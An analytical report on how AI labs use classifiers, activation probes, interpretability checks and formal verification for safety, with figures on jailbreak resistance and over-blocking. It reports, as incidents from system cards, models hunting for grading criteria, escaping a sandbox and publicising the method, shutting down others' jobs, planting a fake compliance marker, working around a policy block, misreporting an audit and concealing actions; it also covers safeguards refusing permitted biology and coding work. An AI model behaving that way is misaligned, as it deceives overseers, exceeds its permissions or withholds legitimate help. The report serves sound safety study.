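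Anthropic began using such classifiers before they became cheap to run. When it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in 2025, it said it could not rule out that they were necessary, an explanation Kramár and colleagues quote. The danger was that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, all of the company's recent frontier models have had classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological uses under ASL-3.

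Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added computing and refusals had limited how widely Anthropic could use the 2025 system. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to bypass but needed 50% more computing. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe.

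| System | Computing added, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

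Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the fall is less impressive than that comparison suggests, because their own rebuilt version of the older design was already at 0.073%.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because serious vulnerabilities were rare in every system. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the older design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have exposed three or four serious vulnerabilities. Testers found one, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if nothing had improved. They found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, though experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the version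 without a probe.

The clearest improvement between the two generations was in cost. The safety tax fell from about a quarter of the model's running cost to about a hundredth, so a lab can afford to screen for many more kinds of misuse. Fit cannot explain this change, because both generations sit in the same place in the pipeline and require equally little of the other stages.

### What a probe reads

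Much of that saving came from the activation probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which carry information about the text so far. A separate classifier ignores these and processes the text again from scratch. A linear probe reuses them:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at one token, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, as it does in a reward model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

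Anthropic's probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, but the two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the larger classifier ran only on the roughly 5.5% of real traffic that the probe escalated.

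Google DeepMind reached a similar design while working on cyberattacks, where harmless requests are unusually hard to separate from harmful ones because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to act as classifiers. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Using Flash only when the probe was unsure gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

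Making probes work on real traffic was the hard part. Some Gemini prompts run to a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much, so the researchers redesigned how the probe combines its scores across tokens. Google now runs probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. The chosen probe missed 42% of one set of automatically generated attacks, and Flash missed 21%.

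OpenAI also uses layers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that identifies the topic and sends only sensitive topics, such as biology, to a monitor that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. A topic filter is simpler to specify, but it also escalates harmless requests, such as help with biology homework. All three companies run a check that uses little compute on everything and a more intensive check on a small remainder, as one would expect when attacks are rare.

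### Interpretability in the shape of a filter

Probes came out of research on understanding neural networks. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio on what a network's intermediate layers represent. Probes have since spread beyond research, which suggests that reading a model's internals is not inherently too difficult or unfamiliar for a lab's routine.

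Activation probes spread in a form that required very little change. Anthropic trained its probe on a quarter of the examples it had already generated for its text classifiers, and set the threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. The probe produced the same kind of score, which the system used for the same decision. Christensen and colleagues observe that established firms tend to "cram" a potentially disruptive technology into their existing market, as RCA did with transistors, and so neutralise it. Labs likewise used probes to read the model's internals where they had used classifiers to read its text.

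The comparison describes how labs adopted probes, but Christensen's remark is also a criticism, which is harder to apply to them. RCA eventually lost ground to Sony once transistors were good enough for televisions, but no rival lab is using a deeper examination of its models' internals to sell them. It is also unclear whether cramming hurt any lab, since a lab can run probes in its products and study interpretability more ambitiously elsewhere, including in checks before release.

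Still, a filtering probe lacks most of what interpretability might offer. Someone must first decide what counts as harmful and label thousands of examples of it. The probe then returns a number, but it doesn't explain why the model was about to answer as it did, and it would not reveal a hidden goal that nobody had thought to label. Commercial use gives researchers a reason to make probes more accurate and cheaper to run, but much less reason to work on explanations.

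### One model, two products

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that a public model of similar ability followed less than three months later. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

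In Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic for cyberattacks and a classifier examines whatever the probe flags. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 partners in cybersecurity get the model without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards and keep the cyber ones.

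Safety training could not easily support this arrangement. It changes the weights, so each combination of permissions would need its own version of the model, with its own tests. A detachable filter lets the company set permissions customer by customer. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, the unrestricted version. The commercial gain came from Fable, which let the company sell the public a model it had considered too dangerous to release widely.

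Anthropic wrote in its system card that it favoured robust, broad classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and it later estimated that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Some of the classifiers also protect its competitive position. One restricts help with building frontier AI models. Anthropic justifies this by the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build a competitor.

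The layer also made it possible to respond quickly to a jailbreak. In June, the US government imposed export controls on the two models after someone found a jailbreak. The models were back by July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Retraining a model of that size in three weeks would have been much harder.

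Anthropic kept the split for version 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and for version 5.2 in November, according to its own *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

This approach depends heavily on the filters. On an internal test of mostly simple hacking tasks, an automated attacker completed 73% with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. A public bounty on very similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts but produced no universal jailbreak. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably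 through a whole one. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to patch them when someone gets through.

### Complaints about over-blocking

Fable 5's users noticed the false alarms quickly. When the model returned in July, many insisted that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

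Anthropic published a figure for this drawback with Fable 5.1. In its side-by-side results, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that, as paddo stresses, had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The drop is noticeable, and far larger than the 1% of added computing would suggest, because a filter's main drawback is the good answers it prevents. Outsiders can make the same comparison for preference fine-tuning on open models whose developers publish versions from before and after it, but not on closed models such as Claude.

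Biologists had the most to complain about, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, explains how the company narrowed the filter. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, without changing the main model. In the company's tests, biology queries went to the weaker model about 85% less often, and people could again ask Fable about their lab results. Progress was slower in cybersecurity. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5.

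To spare users false alarms, Anthropic at first ran its safeguard against frontier AI development without telling them, but within two days of launch it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. The company's apology, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains that a hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers cannot see when they have set it off. Making it visible meant accepting more false alarms until the classifiers improved. Professional biologists are still waiting for a similar improvement. After the August update, Fable continued to hand over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic tells people who need them answered to apply for vetted access.

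## Has interpretability ever decided a release?

No lab has published a case in which an examination of a model's internals stopped or delayed a public release. Since 2025 Anthropic has included such examinations in its system cards, and some findings have changed how it trains its models. Interpretability could matter more in release decisions than in finished products, where an activation probe can block an answer but doesn't affect whether the lab releases the model.

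A lab can use interpretability as research, as evidence in a release decision, or as a gate that a model must pass before release. Research produces papers about how networks work, and releases don't depend on the findings. Executives may consider evidence when they decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't bind them. A lab can turn research into evidence by adding a few pages to a system card. To make that evidence a gate, someone has to give up discretion over the release.

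### What an internal check measures

A single number among a model's activations often has no obvious meaning. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate the patterns. It rewrites the activations $a$ as a much longer list $f$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

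$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training sets the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

An SAE's training loss adds the error in the rebuilt activations to a penalty for every active entry. Suppose three entries rebuild the activations with an error of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.40. A fourth would cut the error to 0.45 but add 0.10 to the penalty, so training leaves it out. An SAE therefore drops details that are small in the activations, including some that might matter for safety.

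Each entry in $f$ is a feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If those are all about stolen passwords, they might call it "data leaks". The name is their interpretation, and an active feature shows only that the network represents the concept. Features for crime will also be active when a model summarises a crime novel.

Steering tests whether a concept affects behaviour. Researchers add a vector $v$ to the activations while the model is writing:

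$$a' = a + s\,v$$

The vector can come from an SAE feature or from the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that describe a test and matching prompts that don't. A positive $s$ strengthens the concept and a negative $s$ suppresses it. If the vector changes behaviour more than random vectors do, the concept probably matters.

The results can still be hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model searching a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model stopped searching and tried ordinary methods. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching, but because it refused the task as unsafe. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and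 a negative attitude to it. A rule that failed any model with a high reading on this feature could therefore fail a model that was about to refuse.

Anthropic also trains a language model, which it calls an activation verbaliser, to translate the activations at a single token into a short description. These descriptions are easier to read than thousands of features but can contain made-up details, so Anthropic trusts a concept more when it recurs across many tokens.

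### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic first used interpretability methods in a pre-release assessment for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved somewhat more. Anthropic described this in the system card and released the model.

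Anthropic ran similar steering tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and added an early form of the verbaliser. The card for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, goes much further. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and picked out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It then sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those where one of these features was unusually active. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups.

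In one case, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its own grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral ones.

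Some of the findings could not have come from reading the model's text. An early version was told to do a task without macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbaliser's descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "compliance marker" and mentioned a trick to mislead checkers. The researchers did not test whether these representations caused the behaviour.

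Anthropic also looked for signs of test awareness that did not appear in the model's written output. It reported finding them in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, compared with seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company. The difference suggests that the verbaliser was detecting something real about the tests, though some of it may be because staff coding sessions are less dramatic than a scenario about shutting the model down.

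The researchers tested whether this awareness mattered by suppressing it in an early version of the model and repeating the behavioural tests. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped with more harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. This result limits how much of the good behaviour could have depended on that representation, but it is weaker evidence if the model also represents tests in other ways.

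These examinations did affect the model, as Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the feature monitoring had revealed. It did not directly reward or punish the model for its feature activations. Doing so could teach a model to avoid the monitor without changing its behaviour, a problem that Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses as "Goodharting".

Anthropic restricted the public release of Mythos Preview for a separate reason, its hacking ability. The evidence for that ability came from the model's behavior, so the company would have had it without any interpretability research.

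### The 24-hour hold

Interpretability had a part in one earlier decision about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let staff use previous models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. It was worried enough about Mythos Preview's abilities to keep the first usable version out of internal coding tools for 24 hours. Only a small testing group had access while people from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel.

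One check repeated the behavioural tests while suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested. Others tested for deliberate underperformance, replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and tested whether the model could be induced to steal its own weights. The group found no sign of a coherent hidden goal and wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The model went into wide internal use on February 24.

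This is the closest published example of an interpretability gate, because the model stayed blocked until the review was over. But the block applied to internal use, and the interpretability work was one part of a broader review. The card doesn't specify any result that would automatically have kept the block in place. A lab can also accept a day's delay to an internal tool much more easily than an open-ended delay to a product.

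The 24-hour review missed the worst problems. During later testing and internal use, early versions of the model took reckless actions. In one test, a researcher's simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In a few cases the model tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions.

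Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, where many of the incidents occurred. Finding rare behaviour takes many transcripts. Restricting access to a small group limited the variety of tasks, and the short deadline led reviewers to focus on blatant faults. Giving the interpretability team more authority would not have helped, because nobody on the review had found a reason to stop.

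The tools did better at explaining incidents after they had happened. When researchers examined incidents in which the model had covered something up, they found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. In one, the model had accidentally seen the answer to an estimation task and used it, then widened the margin of error so that its answer would not look suspiciously accurate. The features helped explain an incident that staff already knew about, which is easier than finding one in advance.

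In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the decision to begin internal use potentially the most important of all, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage before any public release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the review before internal use as an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic planned to repeat the review for future models, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on such reviews.

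### Later system cards

Anthropic has since automated more of the work. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, it gave a Claude-based investigator descriptions of another model's activations and asked it to find places where the descriptions did not match that model's visible reasoning. The investigator worked through transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, and people reviewed the themes it found. Anthropic had used a similar system for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

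In one transcript, the model was auditing expenses, and two rules applied to the same receipt. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The activations decoded at the same tokens included the thought that the grader "likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. In its final report, the model counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

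In another transcript, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a production database. The model considered asking the user but worked around the block instead. Just before it acted, its decoded activations referred to the user's approval, which the user had never given. If the decoding is right, this looks more like a false belief than deliberate disobedience. The two faults would need different fixes, and the action alone does not show which one occurred.

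The card reports these findings in its discussion of how reliable its alignment assessment is. It gives no threshold at which they would have delayed the release, and reports no change to the model because of them. The findings are relevant to a doubt raised in the same card by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, which said it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to ordinary use. When asked to compare real use with a synthetic copy, Opus 5 identified the real one 95% of the time, but it mentioned being tested in only 9.8% of AISI's unprompted evaluations.

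In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" for version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos. It cited uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so outward behaviour changed the rating. The November card for version 5.2 again has a section on the model's internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this usually leads to good decisions. If he is right, internal findings can influence a release, but outsiders can't tell how much.

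OpenAI and Google DeepMind have fewer comparable examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They found a feature for a toxic persona and could change the misbehaviour by steering it. They proposed monitoring such features as an early warning, but the paper describes no release decision. Google DeepMind's clearest regular use of model internals is the probes in Gemini, which work after release. No lab is publicly known to require that a model pass an interpretability test before release.

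### What a gate would need

A release gate needs a threshold that the lab sets before it sees the result. The test-awareness figure for Mythos Preview shows that the outcome can also depend on what the lab counts. Anthropic judged that 29% was low enough, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonably full picture of the model. It had no baseline, because it had not applied the method to earlier models. The detailed results suggest that the 29% is a share of conversations. More than half of investigations, which can each contain several conversations, showed some awareness, though some included open discussion of evaluation in a debriefing. Among individual turns, the figure was under 8%. A 10% limit would therefore pass the model only if the lab counted by turn.

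The lab also has to know how often the check is wrong. Suppose that 2% of candidate models have a serious fault, that the check catches 90% of the faulty ones, and that it raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound ones. These rates are invented. For 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
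| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are true, or about 27%. As with classifiers, false alarms outnumber true ones because real faults are rare.

An executive with a finished model and a launch date could fairly argue for ignoring the alarm, since almost three in four alarms would be false. But the check is still useful, because passing it lowers a model's chance of being faulty from 2% to about 0.2%. Whether the check is worth having depends on how bad a missed fault would be and how long it takes to investigate an alarm.

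A second check would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 87% of the models that failed both would be faulty. However, letting the second check overrule the first would increase the number of faulty models that got through from two to about four. Independence is also hard to achieve when both checks read the same activations. Anthropic's probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with its verbaliser, which shows that the two can differ but not which is right.

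There are too few real releases to measure the error rates. At the rates above, a lab that tested ten candidates a year would see an alarm about every 18 months and catch a faulty model about once every five and a half years. It would therefore need to practise on models whose faults it already knew. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

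That is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if a check caught the planted faults in 18 out of 20 models, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5% would take 59 sound models without a single alarm, and establishing that a model has no faults is much harder than planting one. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Mowshowitz thinks the Mythos Preview assessment would catch many severe problems, but that a misaligned model could pass it with a fairly simple strategy. He says Anthropic's own experiment with a deliberately misaligned model confirms this.

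Labs could start some of the work without better science. A lab could announce which findings would trigger a longer investigation, give a named group the power to delay the release during that investigation, and publish the results of blind tests on models with planted faults. A lab can tolerate more false alarms from a rule that only delays a release than from one that cancels it. Unreliable tools are a good reason not to block a release over a single SAE reading, but a weaker reason to have no rule for handling worrying results.

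### How ready is interpretability?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for speeding up interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A model that wanted to deceive its developers might behave well in every test, so he wanted something like a brain scan that could find the problem anyway. He thought such a scan was likely within five to ten years and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

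A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published disappointing results from using SAE features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of requests it had not seen in training. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs.

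In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team argued that researchers should stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommended choosing a practical problem with a measurable result and trying the simplest method first. One of its examples was Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5, which used fairly simple vectors to answer a question about a real model. Amodei and the team disagree about how far interpretability can go, but both could support much of what now appears in the system cards.

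Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly supports the pragmatists. Anthropic had trouble tracing changes in the model's behaviour to particular internal mechanisms, but sometimes found the cause by simply searching the training data for key phrases. In one transcript, the verbaliser detected signs of reasoning about a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, but the researchers found no matching feature in the sparse autoencoder, which they suspected was too small.

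Google DeepMind's experiment is less decisive for a release gate than for a product filter, because a gate would also have to find faults that nobody had thought to label, and probes can't do that. SAEs and verbalisers can at least suggest concepts to investigate, but neither has a published success rate at finding unknown faults in a leading model, so Amodei's goal remains unproven. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, says in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that interpretability cannot yet "decode internal preferences at even the thermostat level". The system cards don't disprove this, because they report concepts that are active during an action, which is far from a list of the model's preferences.

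Recent work questions the reason for using SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if researchers treat positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

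If this holds for the largest models, researchers could examine the network's own parts and keep the details that an SAE loses. Internal checks would then be simpler and easier to repeat across models. Their error rate would still be unknown, because a fault could lie in how thousands of readable neurons work together, and researchers can learn how often a check finds such a fault only by trying it on models that have one.

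## Why is formal verification applied to software and not to the models themselves?

Formal verification could avoid the unknown error rate that makes an interpretability gate hard to justify, because a valid proof shows that the stated property holds in every case it covers, including cases nobody thought to test. AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce for ordinary software, but no lab has published a proof that a model it sells is harmless. The size of the models is one obstacle, but the larger one is that nobody has precisely defined "harmless".

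### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a network takes two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. Two neurons compare the readings, and the output adds the results:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

An engineer needs to know that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Testing every pair of readings in steps of 0.01 would take 10,201 runs and still leave the values between those steps unchecked.

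The simplest way to prove it is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and so does $h_2$. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because 2 is over the limit. The calculation doesn't account for the two neurons never being active at once.

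A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. When $z$ is between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

The readings cancel, and the engineer has a proof that covers every possible pair of them.

Sometimes straight-line bounds are also too loose, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Here, if $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. The other case is the same with the readings swapped. Two cases are easy to check, but each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 such neurons could need $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

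### What network verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared neural network verification tools in an international competition every year since 2020. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case-splitting and runs both on a graphics chip. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

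A typical task concerns an image classifier and a single picture $x_0$ with the correct label $c$. If $f_j(x)$ is the score the network gives to label $j$, the verifier must prove that

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every other label } j \text{ and every } x \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_0$$

where "within $\varepsilon$" means that no pixel changes by more than that amount. Such a proof rules out an attack that makes tiny changes to this one picture. It doesn't establish that the network recognises stop signs, because no formula defines which images show a stop sign. Even for small networks, researchers prove a substitute for the property people care about.

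Ladner and colleagues write that network verification "remains an open problem". One mundane difficulty is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Earlier verification competitions allowed for this by slightly relaxing the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped relaxing the limits on inputs, but they still could not settle every borderline case for all computers. The same mismatch would affect proofs about language models, which labs often run at reduced precision to save computing.

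### Two obstacles with language models

The chips available in the 2026 competition had at most 24 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3, now an old model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Better hardware would help with the memory shortage, but the number of possible inputs is a harder problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The model also writes its answer one token at a time and adds each token to the next input, so a proof about a whole answer has to follow the network through hundreds or thousands of runs.

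Perhaps AI will find proofs that make the models' size manageable. Even with unlimited computing, though, we would still lack a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove. The competition's usual property is that a small change to the input doesn't change the output. This doesn't carry over to text, where changing one word sometimes should change the answer. For example, a good assistant should respond very differently if a user asks how to poison tenants instead of rats.

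A lab could choose a property that it can state precisely, such as never writing any word on a list. Software could guarantee this by removing those words from the model's options at each step. But people can write dangerous instructions in ordinary words. A more ambitious lab might define a harmful answer as one that a particular classifier flags, and then try to prove that the model never produces one. That definition would be precise, but it would include the classifier's mistakes. For example, a proof that a model never sets off Google's probe for Gemini would not cover the attacks that the probe misses.

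### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to get round these obstacles. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

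Take an AI that controls large batteries on an electricity grid. The world model would contain the physics of how the grid's frequency responds to supply and demand. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. If $W$ is a set of world models, $\varphi$ the specification and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated risk, the verifier has to show that

$$P(\text{the system violates } \varphi \text{ in } w) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W$$

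Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model of the world need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. This is their reply to the obvious objection that nobody can model the world well enough. They also want the model to be conservative where possible. The grid's designers, for example, could allow demand to take any value between two extremes instead of predicting it minute by minute, and the guarantee would then hold for every value in that range.

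This reply is good for a power grid but much less convincing for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. A cautious model of those people would have to include someone who misuses almost any answer, so hardly any answer would pass. A less cautious model might leave out the people who would actually misuse the answer.

An error in the world model can also swamp a very strong guarantee. The total risk is bounded only by

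$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{world model is right}) + P(\text{world model is wrong})$$

Suppose the verifier limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The bound on the total is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. Using several world models, as the proposal allows, reduces the second term without removing it.

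Certificates could help answer another possible objection, that proofs about large neural networks are too hard to find. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For a swinging pendulum with friction, the total energy is a certificate. It always falls, so the pendulum must come to rest, and nobody has to calculate each swing to know this. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that AI can learn certificates for systems too complicated for people to analyse, while a small trusted program checks them. That would make it easier to prove things about a neural controller, but someone would still have to decide what the controller must never do.

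### How Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed course

David Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme began in 2024 with £59 million. It originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". The AI could remain opaque, as long as the gatekeeper let through only plans and controllers that met the specification. Nine teams were to develop guarantees for particular applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

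In November 2025, ARIA abandoned the programme's machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities without the programme's funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled the second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

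Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Besides the speed of AI progress, she gives another reason for the change: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can use an equally capable model without one.

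The programme now provides £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Dalrymple also expects labs to use the programme's proof tools in training, because a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests.

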